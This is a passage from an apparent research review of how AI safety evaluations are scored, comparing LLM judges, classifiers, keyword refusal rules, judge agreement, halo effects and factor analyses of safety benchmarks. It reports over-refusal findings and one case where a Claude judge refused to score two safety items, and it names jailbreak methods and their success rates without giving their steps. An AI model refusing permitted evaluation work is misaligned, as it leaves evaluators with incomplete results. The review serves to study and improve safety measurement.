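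Changing the judge moved the average rate by only about three points when the prompts stayed the same. Changing the wording had a larger effect, since Sonnet's average was about seven points higher with the third wording than with the other two. But the fall in tau can't be due to the prompts, because both experiments used the same 12. The judges seem to have differed more in which models they marked down than in how strict they were overall.

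One reason may be that judges are lenient towards their own answers. An appendix table in the paper, whose figures seem to come from the three-judge experiment, gives a swing of 6.4 points for GLM-5's answers. If that is right, GLM-5 rated at most about 14 percent of its own answers harmful under prompts for which Sonnet had rated 21 to 27 percent harmful. DeepSeek's swing hardly changed.

### Two classifiers on 5.27 million answers

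Scorers can also differ widely when copyright plays no part. In *Position*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) ran ten attack methods against 25 models, using the 300 HarmBench text behaviours that don't concern copyright. They compared two safety classifiers' verdicts on the same 5,269,564 answers. HarmBench's classifier was built on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. The other, from a benchmark of harmful requests called StrongREJECT, was built on the much smaller Gemma 2B. The StrongREJECT classifier scores answers from 0 to 1, and the team counted scores above 0.5 as harmful.

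StrongREJECT consistently reported fewer successful attacks, as the team expected from its stricter definition. The difference varied, reaching 25 points for some attacks and 24 points for some models, so it wasn't a simple level shift. It varied considerably even among four models derived from Mistral 7B. Changing the 0.5 threshold could bring the two classifiers' averages closer, but it probably wouldn't remove these differences between models.

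A simple formula shows when a scorer's mistakes change the order of models:

measured rate = true rate × hit rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

The hit rate is the share of harmful answers that the scorer labels harmful, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless answers that it labels harmful. Suppose models A and B give harmful answers 10 and 20 percent of the time. With a hit rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent for both models, the scorer labels 13.5 percent of A's answers and 22 percent of B's harmful. Both figures are too high, but they rank the models correctly. Any scorer will rank models correctly if its error rates are the same for all of them and its hit rate exceeds its false-alarm rate. If the false-alarm rate is 15 percent for model A alone, A's figure rises to 22.5 percent and A looks worse than B.

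Error rates may well differ in this way, because attacks and defences change how a model writes, and a classifier may not have been trained on such text. Beyer and colleagues cite earlier work that found more false alarms on models protected by circuit breakers, a form of training that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text.

The way researchers count successful attacks can magnify small scoring errors. Many attacks try a long series of prompts and count as successful if the scorer labels any of the answers harmful. If the scorer had a false-alarm rate of 1 percent and its errors were independent, it would record a successful attack on a completely safe model about 10 percent of the time after ten attempts and 63 percent after 100. Errors on similar prompts are not independent, so the real effect is smaller, but two classifiers that differ slightly on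 single answers can still differ greatly on whole attacks.

A classifier's verdict can also depend heavily on which version of the request it is given. In *SoK*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that HarmBench's classifier labelled 83 to 94 percent of a set of saved answers harmful when given the disguised request, but 3 to 18 percent when given the original.

### Keyword rules for refusals

A keyword rule takes less computation than either kind of model and always scores the same answer the same way. *INSEP* (2026) describes a typical one, which searches the first 150 characters of an answer for 23 phrases such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" and "As an AI". Evaluators can adapt the list to the model they are testing. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) recommends choosing phrases to suit the application, and notes that classifiers trained to detect refusals in general may also miss refusals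 worded in a way specific to that application.

A refusal that begins with two sentences of explanation may not reach a listed phrase within 150 characters. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) lists other answers that such rules handle badly, including indirect refusals and partial help.

Many safe answers contain no refusal phrase. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) searched for refusal phrases in answers to risky Chinese questions that its reference labels marked as safe. Of the safe answers from Qwen3.5-397B, 77.7 percent contained such a phrase for sexual content, and about 70 percent did for violence and for illegal activities. An evaluator who treated every answer without a phrase as compliance would wrongly count 22 to 30 percent of these safe answers as harmful. The study used the phrase search only to describe how models refuse, not to score harm. DeepSeek-V3.2's safe answers contained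 refusal phrases less often than Qwen's, so a safety score based on the search would wrongly count a larger share of them as harmful.

The same scoring mistake can raise or lower a model's score, depending on the test. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* data cover 26 models and two sets of prompts: harmless but sensitive ones that the model should answer, and toxic ones that it should refuse. A phrase rule scores both sets. If the rule misses a refusal, the model looks more helpful on the first set and less safe on the second. A model that words its refusals unusually would therefore seem to trade safety for helpfulness, even if it doesn't. The published data include the original answers, so other researchers can rescore them with an LLM judge.

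Gringras shows how much a keyword rule can affect a study's conclusions. An early draft of the scaffolding study described at the start of this report used one to detect refusals. Gringras later compared the rule with an LLM judge on 168 answers to borderline requests.

| Finding | Keyword rule | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Change in over-refusal when a program splits up the question | +32.1 points | +1.2 points |
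| Change in three-way agreement | −28.6 points | 0.0 points |
| Change in DeepSeek's behaviour on borderline requests | −14.2 points | +3.6 points |
| Calls to a model that leak information | 39.3% | 4.4% |
| Kinds of safety behaviour found among the models | Three | One |

Gringras concludes that the keyword rule would have created or reversed all five findings. Most of the errors were in the "partial compliance" category, where the rule put long refusals that explained their reasons. Gringras lists the second and third findings as reversed, although only the third changes sign.

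The requests were borderline cases, so the rule would probably do better on ordinary ones. The LLM judge is also an imperfect standard, since its kappa with a second judge was only 0.54 on the over-refusal benchmark. Gringras gives a kappa of 0.30 for the keyword rule.

Using a keyword filter instead of a model judge doesn't always change the result. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) measured over-refusal with a keyword filter, a GPT-4o judge and a GPT-5.1 judge, and reports that its training method compared well with the alternatives under all three. A filter that misses similar proportions of each model's refusals can still rank the models correctly.

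### What makes scorers agree

Some studies report that different judges agree on nearly every answer. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a form of safety training for models that send each input through only a few of their many subnetworks. GPT-4o-mini judged the trained models' answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safety training. To check the results for one model, OLMoE, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also judged the answers by the same criteria.

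| Jailbreak | Harmless according to GPT-4o-mini | Harmless according to Sonnet 4.6 | Agreement | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 100% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| DeepInception | 100% | 95% | 93% | 95% |
| Persuasion | 98% | 93% | 92% | 91% |

The last column, calculated from the two judges' rates, shows that agreement of 92 to 95 percent is about what chance would produce here, so kappa is close to zero. A program that called every answer harmless would have agreed with Sonnet 96, 95 and 93 percent of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o-mini did.

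The check still supports Liang and colleagues' main result. Before training, the three jailbreaks succeeded against OLMoE 50 to 84 percent of the time, so a difference of four or five points between judges hardly affects the conclusion that the training worked. But the agreement figures don't show that the two judges can identify the same harmful answers, because the answers they scored included almost no harmful ones.

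Agreement of 95 percent can be much further above chance when the answers are more varied. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o agreed on whether the model had complied unsafely in 95.2 percent of 250 answers. The kappa was 0.67, which implies that they would have agreed on about 85 percent by chance alone.

Scorers also agree more when answers need little interpretation. Gringras had GPT-5.2 check 200 scores from four benchmarks. The kappa was 0.93 for BBQ and 0.95 for TruthfulQA, where a scorer only has to see which option the model chose. It was 0.54 for XSTest, where the scorer has to decide whether a written answer is a refusal. High agreement on multiple-choice answers is therefore weak evidence that a judge scores free text well.

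The number of labels also affects how often judges agree. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* had two judges sort answers into three categories, and they agreed substantially more on borderline answers after it merged these into "safe" and "unsafe". Merging labels can never lower raw agreement, because two judges who chose the same narrow label will also share the broader one. The higher figure therefore doesn't mean the judges became more accurate. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) instead lets its judge use a middle score of 0.5 for requests that could serve good or bad purposes, which keeps the doubtful cases visible.

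Some judges do not reach even moderate agreement. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) had three models with 4, 8 and 27 billion parameters judge about 280,000 answers from 15 benchmarks. Any two of them agreed on about 36 to 53 percent of the answers, and all three agreed on 22 percent. If each model had chosen between two labels by coin toss, all three would have agreed 25 percent of the time. The study uses the majority verdict for its main results, which offers little protection against error when the judges agree so rarely.

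Agreement figures usually leave out answers that a judge did not score. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a test of a Brazilian Portuguese model, Claude was the judge and refused to score two of the six safety items, whatever the model had answered. The average was computed from the other four, with no indication that two were missing. The refused items may be the most sensitive ones, so leaving them out can change what the benchmark covers. Zhang excluded 4.6 percent of Sonnet's judgments because a program could not read them, but found similar exclusion rates for all 12 prompts.

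### Agreement without accuracy

When two scorers apply the same definition and disagree on an answer, at least one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 10 percent of answers, their average error rate must be at least 5 percent. But high agreement doesn't put an upper limit on their error rate. Two scorers that are right only 70 percent of the time agree on every answer if they make the same errors, while two that are each right 90 percent of the time agree on only 82 percent if their errors are independent.

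The same reasoning applies to rates. If DeepSeek had one true harmful-response rate under Zhang's definition, at least one of the prompts that gave 13.3 and 37.5 percent was wrong by 12.1 points or more. Zhang had no human labels, so doesn't say which prompt was more accurate. A prompt in the middle of the range would not necessarily be better, since all 12 could be too strict or all 12 too lenient.

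Judges may well share errors, because language models learn from similar text and developers often train them on one another's outputs. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) had two people label 200 answers that a safety judge had already scored, and they found ten harmful answers that the judge had confidently passed as safe. GPT-4o-mini caught none of the ten, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both caught the same one. Checking the first judge against either of these much stronger models would therefore have missed nine of the ten errors.

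GPT-5.6 Sol did much better on answers the first judge had been uncertain about. It caught eight of the nine harmful ones but wrongly flagged 26 percent of the harmless ones. A second judge may therefore help with uncertain cases but do little to reveal mistakes the first judge made confidently.

Some of the ten may not be mistakes. The two annotators disagreed on 29 of the 193 answers that both felt able to judge, and the study used one designated annotator's label in those cases. The annotators also used a published list of hazard categories, while the models followed a separate prompt, so an annotator and a model could disagree and both be right under the definitions they were using.

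Human labels are most useful when they cover the kind of answers that the scorer will judge. Developers usually validate judges on a fixed set of answers, where agreement with people tends to be high. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) instead compared judges with 6,442 human-verified labels from typical adversarial tests. On average, the judges did only slightly better than a coin toss, and they overestimated how often attacks succeeded. By contrast, in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, a person who labelled 185 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts agreed well with the judge (kappa of 0.86). That study varied the form and language of its requests, which may have produced answers that were easier to judge than those from attacks optimised against a model.

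Human labels can also remove a significant difference between models. Beyer and colleagues reanalysed Guan and colleagues' 2024 results for OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on StrongREJECT's 313 requests. An automated judge rated 87.5 percent of o1's answers safe and 78.9 percent of Claude's, a significant difference (p = 0.004). Human checks put the figures at 92 and 90 percent, and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.38). The judge had underestimated the safety of both models, Claude's by 11.1 points and o1's by 4.5, so about 6.6 points of the original 8.6-point gap came from the judge. The automated figures are approximate because Beyer and colleagues read them off a chart.

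Beyer and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new attack or defence check about 100 answers by hand. This should reveal a scorer that fails badly, but it may not be enough for comparing models. With 100 checked answers per model, a difference like the one between 11.1 and 4.5 points would more often than not fail to reach statistical significance. The sample also needs to include answers that the scorer marked as safe, because checking only the flagged answers can reveal false alarms but not the harmful answers it missed.

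## One judge scoring several qualities at once

The rescoring studies mostly asked a judge for one verdict per answer. Many evaluations instead give the judge a rubric, a list of qualities to score separately, such as safety, accuracy and style. The judge's overall assessment of an answer could then influence each score, making the scores correlate more strongly than the qualities themselves do. This is the halo effect, which Thorndike suspected in ratings of teachers. In a safety suite, separate harms could seem to go together only because the judge assessed some answers more favorably overall.

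### Why a high correlation does not prove halo

Suppose a judge scores four answers to medical questions from 1 to 5, once for accuracy and once for adequate warnings. The answers cover every combination of good and bad, so the two qualities are unrelated. The judge forms a general impression of each answer by averaging its two qualities, then moves each score halfway toward that impression.

| Answer | True accuracy | True warnings | Judged accuracy | Judged warnings |
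|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Answer B is accurate but contains no warnings. The judge's general impression of it is 3, which pulls its accuracy score down from 5 to 4 and its warnings score up from 1 to 2. Across the four answers, the correlation between the accuracy and warnings scores rises from 0 to 0.6, while the average of each stays at 3.

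But a correlation of 0.6 doesn't prove halo. A judge with no halo would give the same eight scores to answers that really had those qualities, and a model that gets its facts right may well also include the warnings. Telling the two cases apart requires information from outside the judge's scores, such as another rater's opinion or an edit that changes only one quality.

### Experts, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

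In *Evaluation Metrics*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a multitrait-multimethod matrix from 1,700 news summaries by 17 models. One method was ratings by three experts, who scored the summaries for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The other two were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, run through G-Eval, a procedure with a separate prompt for each quality. These judges are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

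The correlations are Kendall's tau, calculated across the 17 models. The first table shows how closely each method's scores for different qualities agree.

| Pair of qualities | Experts | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence and consistency | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Coherence and fluency | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Coherence and relevance | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Consistency and fluency | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
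| Consistency and relevance | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Fluency and relevance | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Average | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

In 11 of the 12 comparisons with the experts, the language model's scores for two qualities were more alike than the experts' scores were. The second table shows how well different methods agreed about the same quality. Its last row gives the average for different qualities.

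| Quality | Experts and GPT-3.5 | Experts and GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Consistency | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Fluency | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Relevance | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Average, same quality | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Average, different qualities | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

By Campbell and Fiske's criteria, this is a poor result. GPT-4's scores for two different qualities agreed slightly more with each other (0.71) than with the experts' scores for the same quality (0.68). Its coherence score matched the experts' ratings of fluency and relevance (both 0.75) better than their ratings of coherence (0.65). With only 17 models, small differences such as 0.68 against 0.63 could easily be due to chance.

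GPT-4's score for one quality was more closely related to the experts' ratings of the other qualities (0.63) than those ratings were to one another (0.52). A likely explanation is that each of GPT-4's scores blended several qualities, since this result would be surprising if the model had measured each quality separately with some error.

The experts' ratings of coherence and relevance correlated at 0.69, and a factor analysis that allowed for rating error put the relation at 0.86. Xiao and colleagues suspect that both ratings partly measured the same underlying characteristic. If so, the experts' average of 0.52 also includes some halo, and the comparison understates the halo in the language models' ratings.

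### Residual halo in essay scores

A second approach is to estimate the score each answer should have received, then look for halo in the differences between the estimated and actual scores. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, did this in a pre-registered audit, with its hypotheses and analysis fixed before data collection. Twelve judges from four providers scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Each judge scored every essay three times on five competencies, giving all five scores in a single call.

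The audit used a Rasch model, which extends the item response formula that Desai and colleagues applied to benchmark answers:

log(P(score k) / P(next score down)) = essay quality − judge severity − competency difficulty − repetition effect − threshold for k

The left side is the log odds of receiving score k rather than the score just below it. A better essay raises these odds, and a stricter judge or a harder competency lowers them. The fitted model gives an expected score for each combination of essay, judge and competency. The residual is the actual score minus the expected score, divided by the score's expected spread.

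If a judge has an unusually good impression of an essay, the judge's residuals for that essay will tend to be positive on all five competencies. Residual halo is the average correlation between residuals across the ten pairs of competencies. Raw correlations are much less useful because they mostly reflect good writers' tendency to be good at everything. They ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 for the judges and were 0.64 for the human scores.

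Sunkavalli first compared these judges with trained people who had rated two sets of English school essays. The average residual halo was 0.264 for the judges and 0.148 for the people. The difference, 0.116, was just above the pre-registered threshold of 0.10. But the two groups had scored different essays in different languages with different rubrics.

The judges therefore also scored the English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and for each set a single model was fitted to the human and judge scores together. One judge was no longer available, which left eleven.

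| Essays | Judges' residual halo | Two human raters, fitted alone | Same raters, fitted with the judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| English set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 (median 0.19) | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| English set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 (median 0.37) | 0.26 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

This reversed the result. On both sets, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters, and on set 7, no judge showed more than the less halo-prone rater either.

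The human raters' scores were the same in both analyses, but their measured halo rose sharply, probably because the model estimates an essay's quality from all of its scores. With only two human raters, any impression they share is counted as part of the essay's quality and disappears from the residuals. Adding eleven judges makes the estimate depend mostly on the judges' scores, so the humans' shared impression shows up as halo. The results for the Portuguese essays fit this explanation, since twelve judges outnumbered the human scores there, and the human scores had a residual halo of 0.48, higher than that of all but one judge.

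If this is right, the second comparison may be unfair to the human raters, as the first may have been to the judges. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and acknowledges that the second analysis was commissioned only after the first result was known. By the same reasoning, residual halo has a more general weakness. If every judge scored essays higher on all five competencies just for being long, the model would attribute the higher scores to better essays and detect no halo.

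### Criteria that collapse together

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) studied Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from chatbot users. Each of four judges compared every answer with a baseline model's answer and, in one pass, scored it for safety, correctness, completeness, conciseness and style and gave an overall verdict. Averaged over the judges, the rank correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria.

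Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges could not meaningfully distinguish the criteria. They may be right, but these are raw correlations, and stronger models may really be better on several criteria at once. The analysis uses only the judges' own scores, with no outside measure of the five qualities, so it can't show how much of the similarity comes from a halo effect.

When used to predict each overall verdict, the five criterion scores left 26 percent of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts unexplained. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, they left 71 percent unexplained with reasoning on and 87 to 91 percent with it off, so the paper's headline figure of over 90 percent is the top of the range for the worst configuration. The DeepSeek result doesn't fit a simple halo explanation, because if the model's overall impression had determined its five scores, those scores should have predicted its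 overall verdict much better.

Safety may also have behaved differently from the other criteria. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) analysed 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o on the same benchmark and found three underlying factors. Correctness, completeness and style each had a loading of about 0.8 on the first factor, while safety had a loading of 0.10. The published loadings imply a correlation of about 0.90 between completeness and style, but at most 0.18 between safety and any other criterion.

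This could mean that GPT-4o judged safety separately from the other qualities. But most of the benchmark's questions probably raised no safety issue, so the safety scores may have had too little real variation to correlate with the other scores. Distinguishing these explanations would require a test with more harmful requests.

Halo can also make a judge look more reliable than it is. Internal consistency, a common measure of reliability, rises when checklist items agree with one another, and a judge that repeats an error across items increases that agreement. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against lists of ten claims and was wrong on 4.7 percent of the items. If its errors had been independent, internal consistency would have averaged 0.470. But they clustered by question and within answers, and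 the actual figure was 0.522, almost the same as the 0.523 for error-free verdicts.

Zhu points out that Feuer and colleagues compared judges using a related coefficient, Cronbach's alpha. Clustered errors can raise alpha too, so a judge with a higher alpha isn't necessarily more accurate.

### Scoring one criterion per call

One remedy is to ask about each quality in a separate call, so that the judge's earlier scores aren't in the prompt. Sunkavalli tested this on 125 of the Portuguese essays with six of the cheaper judges. Median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. Each call still included the whole essay, so a general impression of it could have influenced every score, which may explain why some halo remained. The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scores for news summaries also came from separate prompts and still correlated strongly.

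When Feuer and colleagues had judges score each criterion alone, the scores changed dramatically but the ranking of models stayed the same. They conclude that scoring all the criteria at once did not cause the problems they found.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) used newer judges and human labels to compare judging with the whole rubric at once and judging one criterion at a time. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash judged answers from seven benchmarks, including essays, dialogues and replies to health questions. The paper also tested whether cheaper classifier-like models could replace these judges. With either procedure, the classifier-like models were significantly less accurate than the judges in at most 6 of 27 comparisons.

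This suggests that separate calls don't change a judge's accuracy much, but it doesn't contradict the essay result, because halo can fall without much change in how often scores match human labels, especially if the labels contain halo too. The same study found that different judges tended to make the same mistakes, which separate calls would not necessarily prevent. It also found that separate calls increase costs much less than they increase the number of requests.

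### Editing one quality at a time

An experiment can avoid the ambiguity of correlations by changing a known quality and watching the score. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, propose two conditions for a valid judge. It should keep its verdict when an edit leaves the quality unchanged, and it should change its verdict when an edit changes the quality enough to make a different verdict correct. They measure each condition as a probability:

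invariance = P(same verdict, after an edit that leaves the correct verdict unchanged)

sensitivity = P(different verdict, after an edit that changes the correct verdict)

Invariance and sensitivity are both necessary, because a judge that always gives the same verdict has an invariance of 1 but a sensitivity of 0, and a judge that changes its verdict after any edit has an invariance of 0 but a sensitivity of 1. Research on judges has mostly tested invariance, for example by checking whether an answer's length or formatting affects the verdict.

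The quality Chen and colleagues tested was whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. For example, a study might support the claim that a method may improve performance in one river basin. Extending the claim to all basins widens its scope, and replacing "may improve" with "substantially and consistently improves" makes it stronger. Human annotators decided whether each edit changed the correct verdict, because using a language model for this would have tested one model against another.

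Seven judges changed their verdicts after about 5 percent of the harmless edits (average invariance 0.945) but only 32 percent of the edits that should have changed them (average sensitivity 0.319). To compare the judges fairly, the team asked each for a graded score and set the cut-off between verdicts so that invariance was at least 0.90. A looser cut-off would have raised sensitivity but also led to more verdict changes after harmless edits. All seven judges noticed wider scope more often than stronger wording, by 12 percentage points on average.

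The same definitions could be used to test for halo directly, because whether an edit should matter depends on the quality being scored. In the medical example, adding proper warnings to answer B should raise its warnings score without changing its accuracy score. The judge with halo would raise the warnings score from 2 to 5 but also the accuracy score from 4 to 5, even though no fact had changed. That extra accuracy point would be evidence of halo no matter how strongly accuracy and warnings are correlated in ordinary answers. Chen and colleagues tested only one quality, so their results don't show how often this happens.

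### Safety criteria and harm categories

Most of this evidence concerns essays, summaries and general text quality, not harmful content. In the closest safety study, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, six judges each answered six yes-or-no questions, all in one prompt, about each response from GPT-4o-mini. The table shows agreement between judges on the English responses, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does but allows more than two judges.

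| Criterion | Regulated advice and automated decisions | Violence, self-harm and other overt harms |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to answer | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Safe | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Helpful | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Gives warnings | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Explains its decision | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Culturally sensitive | 0.19 | 0.03 |

When scoring advice, the judges agreed moderately on whether an answer explained itself but no better than chance on whether it was safe. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, similarly reports high agreement on its defence score and much lower agreement on harm. If each judge's general impression had determined all its scores, agreement would probably have varied less across criteria.

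Some individual judgments are also evidence against a halo effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes mentioned a safety violation when scoring helpfulness or warnings but still labelled the answer safe, when it should have counted the violation under safety too.

Measuring halo would require comparing scores across criteria, which neither result does. Even then, raw correlations would be misleading, because some safety criteria are related by definition. GPT-4o-mini refused most of the violent requests, and a refusal is usually both safe and unhelpful, so a perfectly accurate judge would produce strongly correlated scores for refusal, safety and helpfulness.

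Halo is a plausible risk when a safety suite asks one judge to label the same answer for bias, privacy violations and dangerous advice in a single call. We can't estimate the size of the effect from the essay results, because the essay judges used graded scales for skills that usually go together. Harm labels are often yes or no, and most answers may contain none of the harms.

Halo of this kind also can't explain why the judged refusal benchmarks in Desai and colleagues' collection agreed. Each benchmark has its own requests and answers, so a judge's impression of an answer in one can't affect the scores in another. A judge could still score a particular model's style higher on every benchmark, or score some models more strictly than others.

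A suite could separate its own scores in the same way. If a judge scores half of a model's answers for bias and the other half for privacy, its impression of any single answer can affect only one of the two scores. Halo from individual answers would then not affect the correlation between bias and privacy across models, though a general preference for one model's style could still raise both of that model's scores.

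## Whether the factors found in safety benchmarks are harms or formats

Desai and colleagues labelled their benchmarks by harm and by score format before asking which ones agreed. Factor analysis starts without labels and looks for a few hidden variables, called factors, in many models' scores on many tests that would explain why the tests agree. Researchers then name each factor, usually after an ability or a harm. But tests can also agree because they share a scorer or a response format, and the calculation does not separate the two kinds of agreement.

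### Difficulty, discrimination and the latent trait

Most factor studies of safety benchmarks begin with item response theory. The simple version that Desai and colleagues used gives each test item only a difficulty, b. The two-parameter version adds a discrimination, a:

P(model m passes item i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−aᵢ(θₘ − bᵢ)))

As before, θ is the model's trait level, called latent because researchers can only infer it from the model's answers. An item's discrimination is how steeply the chance of passing rises with θ near the item's difficulty. With a discrimination of 2, a model one unit above the item's difficulty passes 88 percent of the time and a model one unit below passes 12 percent. With a discrimination of 0.5, the figures are 62 and 38 percent, so the item provides much weaker evidence about which model is safer.

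Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted this formula to six safety benchmarks, mainly to find small sets of items that reproduce the full rankings. Estimated trait levels ranked the models almost exactly as plain scores did, as expected, since both summarise the same answers. But the trait levels spread out models near the maximum score. On a set of 1,000 adversarial dialogues, scores of 95.7 and 99.9 percent could correspond to trait levels nearly five units apart. Those scores differ by about 42 answers, and a scorer that wrongly flagged a few percent of one model's answers could produce most of that difference. Item response theory therefore doesn't remove scorer error and can magnify it near the maximum score.

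Spagliardi and colleagues fitted one trait to each benchmark separately, so they report no factors. They acknowledge that safety may not be a single trait and recommend versions of the formula with several traits.

Researchers can compare benchmarks by running a factor analysis on the trait levels. A loading measures how strongly a benchmark is related to a factor. If two benchmarks load on a single factor at 0.9 and 0.8, the factor predicts a correlation of 0.72 between them (0.9 × 0.8). The square of each loading is the share of variation between models that the factor explains on that benchmark, here 81 percent and 64 percent. The average of these shares over all the benchmarks is the share of variation that the factor explains overall. "Explains" is meant only statistically, since a factor that reflects a shared scorer can explain as much variation as one that reflects a shared harm.

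### Three factors from eight benchmarks

The largest analysis of this kind is *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026). They collected answers from 192 models to 5,255 items in eight safety benchmarks, and kept the 5,067 items on which models differed and the scorer returned a result. They fitted the two-parameter formula to each benchmark separately, which gave each model up to eight trait levels, and ran the factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores. As in Desai and colleagues' analysis of single answers, the item difficulties absorb level shifts, so the shifts don't affect the factors.

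One factor explained 47 percent of the variation in the eight trait levels, two explained 69 percent and three explained 77 percent. These figures don't apply to single answers, which are harder to predict.

The one-factor model fitted badly, scoring 0.32 on a common measure of misfit where values below 0.06 count as close. The choice between two and three factors is less clear. On another index, which should reach 0.95, two factors scored 0.88 and three scored 0.97. But a comparison with random data supported three factors in one version and two in another, and an analysis of individual answers favoured two or three depending on the criterion. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues regard "at least two" as the firm conclusion and use three to describe the rest of the structure.

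The three factors are labelled refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness has HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark (AHB) at one end and the over-refusal test OR-Bench-Hard at the other. The same contrast appears when a single dimension is fitted to all the answers, with loadings of 0.92 for HarmBench, 0.90 for SORRY-Bench and −0.64 for OR-Bench-Hard. Refusal strictness has a correlation of 0.65 with contextual harm but only 0.01 with truthfulness.

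The truthfulness and contextual harm factors each include only two benchmarks, so the evidence for each is little more than one correlation. For truthfulness, the correlation between TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer is 0.52. For contextual harm, the correlation between AdvBench and Health-ORSC is 0.58.

### Naming the factors after their scorers

All eight benchmarks let the model write its own answer, so response format can't explain why they form three groups. But the scorers differ, because the team used the one each benchmark prescribes.

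| Factor | Benchmark | Intended to test | Response format | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Free text | LLM judge |
| Refusal strictness | SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Free text | Fine-tuned language model |
| Refusal strictness | AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Free text | LLM judge |
| Refusal strictness (reversed) | OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests | Free text | LLM judge |
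| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | Free text | BLEURT-20, a model that measures similarity between texts |
| Truthfulness | Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Free text | Classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Free text | String match |
| Contextual harm | Health-ORSC | Contextual harm | Free text | String match |

The factors could just as well be named after the benchmarks' scorers, as "large language model", "smaller text model" and "string match". There are 210 ways to divide eight benchmarks into a group of four and two pairs, and the analysis produced the one that matches these scorers. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the scorers could be grouped differently. If SORRY-Bench's fine-tuned model were grouped with Do-Not-Answer's classifier, the match would no longer be perfect.

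The harm-based names also fit some benchmarks poorly. Do-Not-Answer loads on the truthfulness factor although it tests refusal, and AdvBench loads on the contextual-harm factor although it consists of direct requests. AHB, the benchmark that does hide harm in context, loads on the refusal-strictness factor instead. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) rewrote harmful requests in literary and other humanities styles, which raised their success rate from 3.84 percent to between 36.8 and 65.0 percent.

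Comparing pairs of benchmarks that measure the same trait with different scorers, or different traits with the same scorer, can help determine whether the factors should be named after harms or formats.

| Pair | Same trait? | Similar scorer? | Result | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench and SORRY-Bench | Yes | Yes | Same factor (0.89) | Neither |
| HarmBench and AdvBench | Yes | No | Different factors | Scorer |
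| HarmBench and Do-Not-Answer | Yes | No | Different factors | Scorer |
| TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer | No | Roughly | Same factor (0.52) | Scorer |
| AdvBench and Health-ORSC | No | Yes | Same factor (0.58) | Scorer, if both count refusals as passes |
| HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard | No | Yes | Same factor, opposite ends (about −0.7) | Trait |

HarmBench and AdvBench are the most informative pair because their requests are so similar. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, some of HarmBench's direct requests came from sources such as AdvBench. One plausible reason the two separate is that string matching misses safe answers that lack a stock refusal phrase. AdvBench may also be too easy for recent models, which would leave its scores with little variation to share with HarmBench.

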